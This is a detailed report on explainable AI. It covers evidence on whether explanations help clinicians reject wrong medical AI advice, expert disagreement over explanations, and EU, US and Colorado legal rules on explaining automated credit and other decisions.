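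Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of medical imaging. Explanations had a positive effect on understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, on trust in 24 of 33 and on decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those had positive results. The count for decisions is probably too favourable, because some studies compared an explained AI with no AI. The review cites as a positive example a study in which the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an explained AI, but it had already reached 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone. About 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias, often because very few clinicians took part. In the only study of a real emergency department that the review rates as having a low risk of bias, 45 physicians did not change their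 diagnoses when they saw predictions with heatmaps.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how explanations can improve results without helping people to spot errors. Written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If 80 of 100 recommendations were correct, these rates would produce about 64 good decisions without explanations and 67 with them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which explanations improved clinicians' overall record of accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, but an overall score like this can rise even if people reject fewer errors.

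Explanations from language models raise the same problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. The citations offer support for an answer but don't show how the model reached it. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

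| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When most of the physicians thought a citation supported the answer, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. But relying on this judgement made them most vulnerable when a wrong answer came with a passage on the right disease or drug that did not settle the question. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the citations, so physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been readier both to see support and to switch.

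Some designs may do better. Ud Din and colleagues describe one system that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis and another that showed similar past cases. Both improved accuracy, perhaps because they made clinicians compare alternatives, but they were tested with only 10 and 16 readers. Wrong advice still lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*.

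### Experts who disagree

Using "the expert" as the standard assumes that experts in the same field would approve of the same explanation. The 2024 melanoma study measured how far they agree. When clinicians diagnosed images alone, they also chose features from the list to explain each diagnosis. The researchers compared every two clinicians who had seen the same image, using a score that runs from 0 for no features in common to 1 for identical choices:

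overlap = 2 × features both chose ÷ (features the first chose + features the second chose)

If one dermatologist names three features and another names two, and they share one, the overlap is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average in the study was lower, at 0.28, and the median was close to zero, so about half the pairs had almost no overlap. Some of those pairs probably also disagreed about the diagnosis.

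The overlap between the clinicians and the AI was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, and the system matched clinicians about as well as they matched each other. But an overlap of 0.27 also means that most clinicians would have given largely different reasons from the AI's, so an explanation can do well by this standard and still surprise the dermatologist who reads it.

Pooling opinions solves part of the problem. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, at least six physicians reviewed each chest x-ray for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, and their combined judgement served as the correct answer. Individual physicians matched it 81% of the time. If physicians disagree mostly because of slips or close calls, the combined answer is probably better than any one physician's.

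Pooling works less well for explanations, because several reasons can be good. Suppose one dermatologist points to grey patterns and black dots, a second to black dots and white lines, and a third to unusual blood vessels. A majority list would contain only black dots. An explanation that named the vessels would fail by that standard, even if the third dermatologist was right and the model had relied on them.

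Experts may also disagree about what good practice is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts who assessed AI judged it by different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores cannot resolve this. If one therapist thinks a chatbot should reassure a distressed user and another thinks it should challenge the user, an average score represents neither view. *To explain or not to explain?* similarly argues that clinicians may have no shared ground truth for checking an explanation.

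People with different levels of experience also respond differently to explanations. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining skin under magnification tended to benefit slightly more from the explanations, and those who rarely did these examinations lost the most accuracy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. A panel of senior specialists could therefore approve an explanation that misleads the junior doctors who will use it. Because the choice of panel influences the verdict, a developer who reports that "experts approved" should also say which experts were asked, how many dissented and why.

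### Validation as an alternative

In 2021, before most of these trials, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that medicine should rely on thorough validation of a model's performance instead of explanations of single cases. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general. But a doctor who reads an explanation of the model's output for one patient often cannot tell whether it makes sense, and falls back on intuition.

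Heatmaps make this mistake easy. If one marks the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist will find a suspicious feature there and assume that the model used it, but the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. Validation does not depend on anyone's interpretation, because developers count the model's errors on patients who were not in the training data, first from the hospitals that supplied that data and then from others.

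The main objection is that a doctor cannot tell from an error rate when to override the model. Even if she knows it is right for 90% of patients, she does not know whether her patient is one of the other 10%. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. A doctor who reads that asthma lowered her patient's risk score has a reason to ignore the score.

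The asthma rule might even have passed validation, since it would predict well at any hospital that sent patients with asthma to intensive care. Reporting error rates separately for these patients would not help either, because the error would appear only once a hospital acted on the model.

This is a good argument for looking inside a model, but a weaker one for explaining single cases on the ward. The pneumonia researchers caught the rule during development, a use of explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. A doctor with a few minutes to decide may not notice the problem or know enough about how the hospital treated earlier patients. The trials with wrong advice suggest that such doctors often follow the model.

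The type of data also matters. Cinà and colleagues concede that a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney cannot know whether the model recognised a kidney. But a blood-sugar value has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether the model should rely on it. The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues is therefore strongest for images, which provide most of the evidence. Far fewer studies have tested whether explanations based on patient records help doctors override wrong advice.

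Cinà and colleagues also reject the idea that we must choose between validation and explanation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients may differ from those a hospital treats. Explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. This is a reasonable argument for giving developers explanations, but it doesn't mean that every doctor needs one with every prediction.

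*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) restates the case for verification and cites, among other evidence, a trial in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they saw a biased model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations, so the model's bias caused the fall. The trial supports checking models for bias before use, but does not show that explanations reduced accuracy further.

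### What experts can judge

Experts are often the only people who can say why a factor predicts an outcome. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that a patient would soon die. Anyone who works on a ward understands why, and can see that the predictions will go wrong if visiting habits change, which the hospital could not have learned from an error rate based on past records.

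But the expert's reaction helps the developer judge the model only if the model relied on the priest's visits. If it did not, the developer should replace the explanation method, and the model may be fine. So developers should test whether an explanation is faithful before asking experts whether it makes sense. They can do this without an agreed right answer. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes checking whether the features an explanation names are the ones that best predict the model's outputs.

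Experts also cannot tell from a handful of cases whether a model fails more often for certain patients. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends combining whole-model explanations with measures of how the model treats different groups. It also suggests comparing the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions, and warns that these factors may overlap. If they do, a faithful explanation of an incorrect prediction may look like an explanation of a correct one.

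| Question about an explanation | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do its terms make sense to the people who will use it? | Those users, including junior staff |
| Is a factor medically credible, or a by-product of how hospitals treat patients? | Several experts, once a test has shown that the explanation is faithful |
| Did the model rely on the factors named? | Changing the inputs or the model |
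| For which patients is the model often wrong? | Error rates for each group, from records that reflect how the hospital will use the model |
| Does it help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice? | A trial that includes both and reports them separately |

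## What European law requires and who settles disputes

In the European Union, regulators and courts have the last word on whether a company has adequately explained a decision to refuse someone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. National data protection authorities and courts enforce the law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets it for all of them. The GDPR does not define "meaningful", and lawyers disagreed for years about whether it contained a right to an explanation at all. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) traces the dispute to the law's wording. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the non-binding introduction, while the binding articles are more technical and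 seem narrower.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the company had assessed her, and successive bodies gave different answers about how much it had to tell her.

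The company gave CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". It argued that anything more was a trade secret. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged that order in the Federal Administrative Court and lost in October 2019. The judges found that CK could not understand from the company's answer how it had predicted her behaviour, and that, at the very least, the company had not properly explained why it could not tell her more.

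That decision was final, but someone still had to work out exactly what the company should send. CK turned to the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement. The city rejected her request, saying the company had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since losing in court.

CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges thought that only an expert could determine what the company had to disclose, and the expert they appointed asked for four things:

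- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

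An invented example shows how these answers differ. Suppose a score is the average of the points for age, address and length of residence, and the pass mark is 50. One person gets 60, 10 and 50 points, and another gets 10, 60 and 50. Both score 40 and fail. The three factors have equal weight for both people, but address lowers the first person's score and age lowers the second's. If they had the formula, their points and the intervals, both could see what had counted against them and recalculate their scores.

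The information CK had received, including the score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. "Equal weighting" may have accurately described a score that the operator never used. The Vienna court therefore had a particular reason to want the explanation checked, and in February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what counts as meaningful information and whether CK must be given enough to verify it.

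### The Court's test

Three years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the GDPR does give people "a genuine right to an explanation". Even if its system is complex, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

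The Court derived this test from the purpose of the right. People have the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation is therefore mainly meant to help people contest decisions, although the Court also mentioned other rights that access to information supports, such as having data corrected or erased.

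The words "actually applied" exclude plausible but unfaithful explanations, as well as faithful explanations of the wrong score. If the operator had received a different assessment from the one CK saw, she was entitled to see that assessment, and the company had to explain how it reached it.

Faithfulness is not enough, however. The Court held that a company cannot meet its duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company may still include a formula, and it is unclear whether a very simple one would be enough on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets the judgment as excluding a formula that "the person cannot use", but many applicants could use the three-term rule in the loan example to work out their own scores. The Court asked what CK would need to understand the score, rather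 than what someone would need to check it, as the expert in Vienna had.

The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find an explanation understandable enough if the company told CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, the person with 60 points for age, 10 for address and 50 for length of residence needed 30 more. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with 90 for age, 40 for address or 80 for length of residence. The Court did not say which of these to mention. It also did not name a baseline for companies that prefer feature attributions, whereas the official US commentary on refusal notices does.

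A single counterfactual would probably fail another part of the test, because it does not show the applicant which of her data the lender used. A careful lender would list all the data it used and describe more than one variation.

Counterfactuals also serve recourse better than contestation, which the Court considered the main purpose of an explanation. Someone who learns that she would have passed with a different address can object to the use of addresses, but she does not learn why the company thinks her address predicts whether she will pay. The Court required the company to explain how it reached the result, but not to justify the rule.

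The Court also left open how CK could tell whether an explanation was true. The Vienna judges had asked whether the information must let her confirm that the decision was really based on what the company told her. The Court addressed only the accuracy of her personal data, which she can check under another part of the same article. It did not give her a right to the expert's list of other people's scores or rule on each of the seven items the Vienna judges had proposed as a minimum. CK can therefore insist on a faithful explanation, but she may have to rely on someone else to check that she has received one.

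### Who weighs trade secrets

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data can no longer decide for itself to withhold it. According to the Court of Justice, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person asking may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

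This takes the decision away from the party with the strongest interest in secrecy. Disclosure to an authority also harms a company less than disclosure to a customer, since the authority's staff must keep the information confidential. But CK might still see less than the judge. The Vienna court had asked what minimum she should receive in that case. The Court of Justice set no minimum and said only that secrecy must not lead to a refusal of all information. The judge or authority weighing secrecy against access must also understand the model. The Vienna judges needed an expert for a credit score used for a phone contract, and an authority with many complaints may not be able to appoint one for each.

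The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Vienna court therefore still had to determine what the company must send CK, more than five years after the federal court had ruled in her favour. Courts in other countries must follow the same interpretation, though they have some discretion in applying it. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company has to disclose only aggregate weights. Such a disclosure would be a whole-model explanation, similar to the "equal weighting" that the Austrian federal court found insufficient. It is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's view that people are entitled to an explanation of the result in their own case.

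### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies used to argue that they made no such decisions, because they only supplied a score and the lender decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman had asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score, but SCHUFA would describe its method only in general terms.

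The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the lender usually could not give one because it lacked the information. The Court had paused CK's case until it decided this one.

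National courts still have to determine when a lender draws strongly on a score. A loan officer who approves every applicant above a set score clearly does. If the officer regularly departs from the score after speaking to applicants, the lender may not be drawing strongly on it, and the agency's calculation might then fall outside the GDPR right.

### Three overlapping rights

Two newer laws also give people a right to an explanation. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers consumer lending and takes effect through national laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers decisions based on AI systems for the "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits.

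| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
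| Who must explain | The controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how to use the data | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must give | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences | A "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
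| Applies from | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, on the most natural reading |

Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, treats the GDPR rights as the core and the other two laws as "finishing touches". The directive still adds a good deal for borrowers. It applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Borrowers can also give the lender their view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* regards the GDPR as an important guide to what lenders must explain, because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's. The Court's test in CK's case will therefore probably influence refusal letters under the directive too.

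The rights overlap in some cases and leave gaps in others. If a bank's software automatically rejects a consumer based on a score the bank bought from a credit agency, the agency may owe her an explanation under the GDPR while the bank owes her one under the directive. The agency and the bank could give different reasons, and both could be right. CK would probably gain nothing from the directive, because paying monthly for a phone service does not normally count as credit. If a recruiter rejects someone after considering an AI system's ranking, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 becomes important.

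A patient diagnosed with the help of AI may have none of these rights. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and many diagnostic systems count as high-risk under a different part of the Act because they are medical devices. The GDPR right usually does not apply either if a doctor makes the final diagnosis.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so a refused borrower may gain little from it. She could still argue that it also entitles her to an account of the AI system's role in the procedure, which none of the four explanations in the loan example contains. She would need to know whether a person looked at her score and was free to depart from it. The right also covers the "main elements of the decision", which depend on the choice of baseline, but Article 86 contains no rule for choosing one.

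### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the exceptions. The main exception is Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties of the companies that supply and use them. These sections apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies against assuming that the Omnibus postponed everything.

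A deployer could still argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that gives Annex III systems that status is in a section postponed until then. Only a court can settle the point, but this argument is probably the weaker one, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and lawmakers who postponed other provisions by name could have named Article 86 too.

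SRD Rechtsanwälte explain that systems already in use before the new dates generally have to meet the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A deployer might claim that this exemption also covers Article 86.

Even if the right already applies, people may not know that they can use it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Until late 2027, a job applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about her, even though the AI Act does not yet require the employer to tell her that it used such a system.

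### From legal words to explanation methods

To comply, developers must translate these legal standards into technical ones. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area of law requires different properties from an explanation. A method that satisfies a director who must answer to shareholders may therefore be inadequate for a borrower who wants to contest the refusal of a loan. They also concluded that existing methods do not fully provide the required properties, and are weakest in faithfulness, which they call correctness, and in indicating how certain an explanation is.

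*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by their potential to comply with the Act. To produce this ranking, a legal expert on the team first grouped the Act's provisions and recitals into explanation requirements. The team then marked whether each requirement made faithfulness, simplicity and robustness (stability when the input changes slightly) mandatory or desirable, or left them unspecified.

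Such a ranking can help a developer discard unsuitable methods. But the AI Act sets no minimum score for faithfulness, so the ranking depends on how one team interpreted the Act's general wording. A court does not have to agree with that interpretation, and a method with good average scores can still produce an unfaithful explanation for the person who complains.

### What legal experts made of standard explanations

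Another approach is to show lawyers some explanations and ask whether they are good enough, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) did in *The explanation dialogues*. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour. In the questionnaire, each expert played the in-house legal adviser of an imaginary bank whose model had rejected two loan applicants. The model had correctly predicted that one was a high risk but had misjudged the other.

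All nine experts saw a chart of SHAP values for the whole model, together with two of three explanations of a single case. The first gave the applicant's SHAP values. The second came from DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals. The third came from LORE, which produces one rule for why the model refused the applicant and another for what would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Would it let the customer contest the decision? | Would it let her check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
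|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, single case | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE rules | 4 | Divided between no and undecided | Divided |

The experts found most of the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Even an interviewee "who has read a paper or two" struggled. They generally preferred single-case explanations to the whole-model chart, which had no information about the applicant, and several wanted text alongside the charts. One thought the counterfactuals would please a customer by showing her how to improve her chances, but found them no help in judging whether the bank had discriminated. This fits the suspicion that the Court's suggested format is more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision.

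Two interviewees wanted the bank to add a justification. Someone who contests a decision has to argue that it was wrong, and a list of influential factors gives them few of the arguments they need. Another expert said, in effect, that explanations usually help people understand what caused a decision and aren't meant to show whether it was lawful. The experts cared little whether the model had been right about the applicant. One said they needed to know how the model worked whatever the result.

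State and colleagues conclude that they cannot say that any of these methods complies with the GDPR. Their study is too small to show what lawyers in general think. Only four experts judged the LORE rules. Even if the profession were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, four randomly chosen lawyers would all give the same answer one time in eight (2 × ½⁴). These experts were not chosen at random, since the researchers found them through their professional network, and most were academics. The researchers also acknowledge asking leading questions.

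The researchers told the experts to assume that the bank was truthful, which probably influenced their questionnaire answers, where they saw no conflict of interest between bank and customer. In the interviews, one expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions", although most of the others leaned towards seeing none. The researchers designed the study before the judgment in CK's case, so the experts could not apply its test. A bank can use their answers as a list of objections that its lawyer might raise, but not to estimate how common those objections are or to predict what a court would decide.

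### When a supplier holds the evidence

Many lenders and employers buy their AI systems or scores from other companies. The directive and Article 86 still make the lender or employer responsible for the explanation, although the supplier may hold much of the evidence. For a lender that buys credit scores, the information might be divided like this:

| What the applicant needs to know | Lender | Supplier |
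|---|---|---|
| Her score | Yes | Yes |
| All the data that went into it | Only what the lender sent | Yes |
| How the data produced the score | No | Yes |
| The pass mark | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Whether a person reviewed the result | Yes | No |

Neither company can produce a reliable counterfactual alone. The supplier can calculate how a different address would have changed the score, but only the lender knows whether the new score would have been enough. Without the supplier's help, the lender can truthfully write "your score was 40 and we require 50", but that explains only how the lender used the score, not why the applicant received it.

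The SCHUFA ruling reduces this problem for credit scores by letting applicants go directly to the agency, at least where the lender draws strongly on the score. It helps less when the lender runs bought software on its own computers. The lender is then the controller, and the supplier may never handle personal data. Under the GDPR, authorities can demand information from controllers and from companies that process data on their behalf, but such a supplier may be neither. *Enabling contestation*, which deals with AI used by courts, warns that outside developers' trade secrets could similarly prevent an explanation. It argues that the right to an explanation should also be a design requirement, so that people can contest a system's results.

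*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses the AI Act using the example of a system that predicts how long intensive-care patients will stay. The Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, but this duty is in one of the postponed sections. If Article 86 already applies, deployers of Annex III systems must give explanations for sixteen months before the Act obliges their suppliers to help them interpret the results.

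Even then, a manual that describes a system in general does not explain one person's result. To explain that result, someone must have kept the applicant's data, the model version and the pass mark used on the day of the decision. If the supplier has since updated the model, rerunning her data may give a different score and different reasons. CK's dispute had lasted more than five years when the Court of Justice told the company to explain what it had "actually applied". Hummel and colleagues also point out that the Act mainly regulates suppliers and deployers and barely addresses the needs of end-users, such as the clinicians who work with the predictions. A supplier could meet its duty to the hospital with documents that no doctor finds useful.

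Lenders can reduce the gap by demanding access to single-case evidence before signing a contract. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, looks for a legal basis for such preparation in Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. On this approach, a lender that buys a system it cannot explain may be at fault before it refuses anyone. But Article 25 binds the controller, not the supplier, so a small lender would still depend on what a large supplier is willing to provide. Franke (2025) treats explanations as a public good and proposes an intermediary institution between consumers and scoring companies. This would spare borrowers from extracting explanations alone, as CK had to, but the institution would need access to the companies' models.

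## How other regulators and technical standards specify explanations

In CK's case, the Court of Justice described what an explanation must achieve and left its content to the judges in Vienna. Other authorities try to specify the content before anyone complains. American credit law requires a short list of reasons, and Colorado's legislature has told the attorney general to write detailed rules. Regulators in Britain and Canada publish guidance, as do international standards bodies.

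### The reasons in an American refusal letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate and requires them to tell refused applicants why they were refused, or that they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state its specific, principal reasons. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the passing score.

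The official commentary on Regulation B does not set how many reasons a lender must give, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, it may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she will not see what that has to do with repaying a loan. However, it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The reasons therefore have to be faithful, but they can be implausible, and the lender does not have to justify using them.

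The commentary lets the lender choose how to select the principal reasons. The lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or it may use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

The two baselines can give different results. Suppose the applicants who only just passed in the loan example are the two described earlier. They average an income of 45,000 euros, 1.5 late payments and 1.5 years at the address, for a score of 18 − 7.5 + 1.5 = 12.

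| Factor | Points lost against all applicants | Points lost against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 6 |
| Late payments | 1 | 2.5 |
| Years at address | 3 | 0.5 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list "income and length of residence" under one method and "income and late payments" under the other. Both letters would comply with the commentary, but only the second would prompt the applicant to check for a late payment recorded by mistake.

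### What the withdrawn circulars added

In two circulars, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has explained how these rules apply to complex models. In May 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. It added that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

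The second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form attached to Regulation B, which has a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest box if the real reason is something else. If a lender used a model that led it to refuse someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

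The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act, Regulation B and the official commentary stayed in force, so lenders must still know and state their principal reasons, and applicants can still sue under the act. But only the circulars discussed shopping habits and checking post-hoc explanations, so lenders now have more room to argue about how specific their reasons must be and how well they must check those explanations.

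The bureau both issued and withdrew the circulars without a public comment procedure. To change Regulation B itself, it would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments. Guidance lets a regulator respond quickly to a new kind of model, but a lender or applicant who relies on it may lose it just as quickly.

A list of reasons gives lenders a good deal of certainty, because they can prepare the wording in advance and train staff to use it. Such a list suits models that add up separate factors. It fits less well when factors interact, as in Shanklin and colleagues' case, where a short credit history and heavy use of credit raised the risk only in combination. An applicant could read both factors in a letter and still not learn that correcting either one would be enough.

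### Colorado leaves the details to its attorney general

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) is the March version of the new bill the group drafted. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May.

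Colorado's new act applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If an automated system materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The legislature left the details to the attorney general because the right content and format may differ between sectors, according to the bill as introduced (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026).

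In August, the attorney general's department published draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). They would require the deployer to state the principal reasons for the outcome, and they resemble Regulation B closely. "Internal standards or policies" is again too vague, and a deployer must name any factor that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. The draft also goes further than Regulation B in several ways:

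- If a reason rests on an inference, the letter must identify the inference and the data behind it. An employer that guessed an applicant's socioeconomic status from her job history and location would have to tell her so.
- If a reason rests on a score, the letter must give the score. A landlord might have to write that a tenant's risk of damaging the property was 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.
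- The letter must describe what people contributed, for example that an employer gave the system's score and the interviewers' scores equal weight.
- If information was missing, the letter must say what the system would have needed.

Under Colorado's proposed rules, a deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would not be complying. The CFPB took a similar position in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but Colorado's rule would be binding. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers could no longer use a tool for decisions in Colorado if its supplier cannot produce the reasons behind an individual result. The draft therefore gives customers a strong reason to ask for evidence explaining individual results before they buy.

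Lenders would not have to send a separate notice under the Colorado act if their notice under federal credit law also told applicants how to get more information about the system and how to use their rights under the act. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed the clear standards for when a federal notice is sufficient. A refused tenant might learn more than a refused borrower, because the landlord must disclose its inferences, while the lender only has to meet the federal standard for reasons.

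### How specific is specific?

The draft gives sample sentences for several sectors. A school that offers half a scholarship might write that the principal reasons were the student's income, bank statements and grades. An insurer might cite a customer's earlier claims and "inferences about your likelihood of submitting future claims based on your geographic location". The department says these examples are only illustrations and that deployers should not base their disclosure decisions on them, but cautious companies will probably copy them.

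Most of these sentences name a kind of data without saying what was wrong with it. Under the draft, even "health condition information" counts as a specific reason. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, criticises this approach in a comment summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A job applicant who reads that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to check. If she read instead that her record showed four months of relevant experience and she needed twelve, she could dispute the record, the way the employer applied the criterion, or what it inferred from her experience. Thornhill also separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. A landlord may explain faithfully why a tenant scored 82 without explaining why that score justifies a double deposit.

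The August rule on reasons sets no baseline or method for selecting them. It lets deployers add statistics on how other people scored, but doesn't require this. In the loan example, either of the two-reason letters would apparently be acceptable, as they are under federal law. The rules leave a company much more certain about the form of the letter, down to 12-point type on paper, than about which reasons to include.

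### What business and consumer groups asked for

The department revised its draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

| Subject | Draft of 6 October | What the Chamber wants |
|---|---|---|
| Start date (Rule 1.3) | 1 January 2027, with a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" | At least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period or staged dates |
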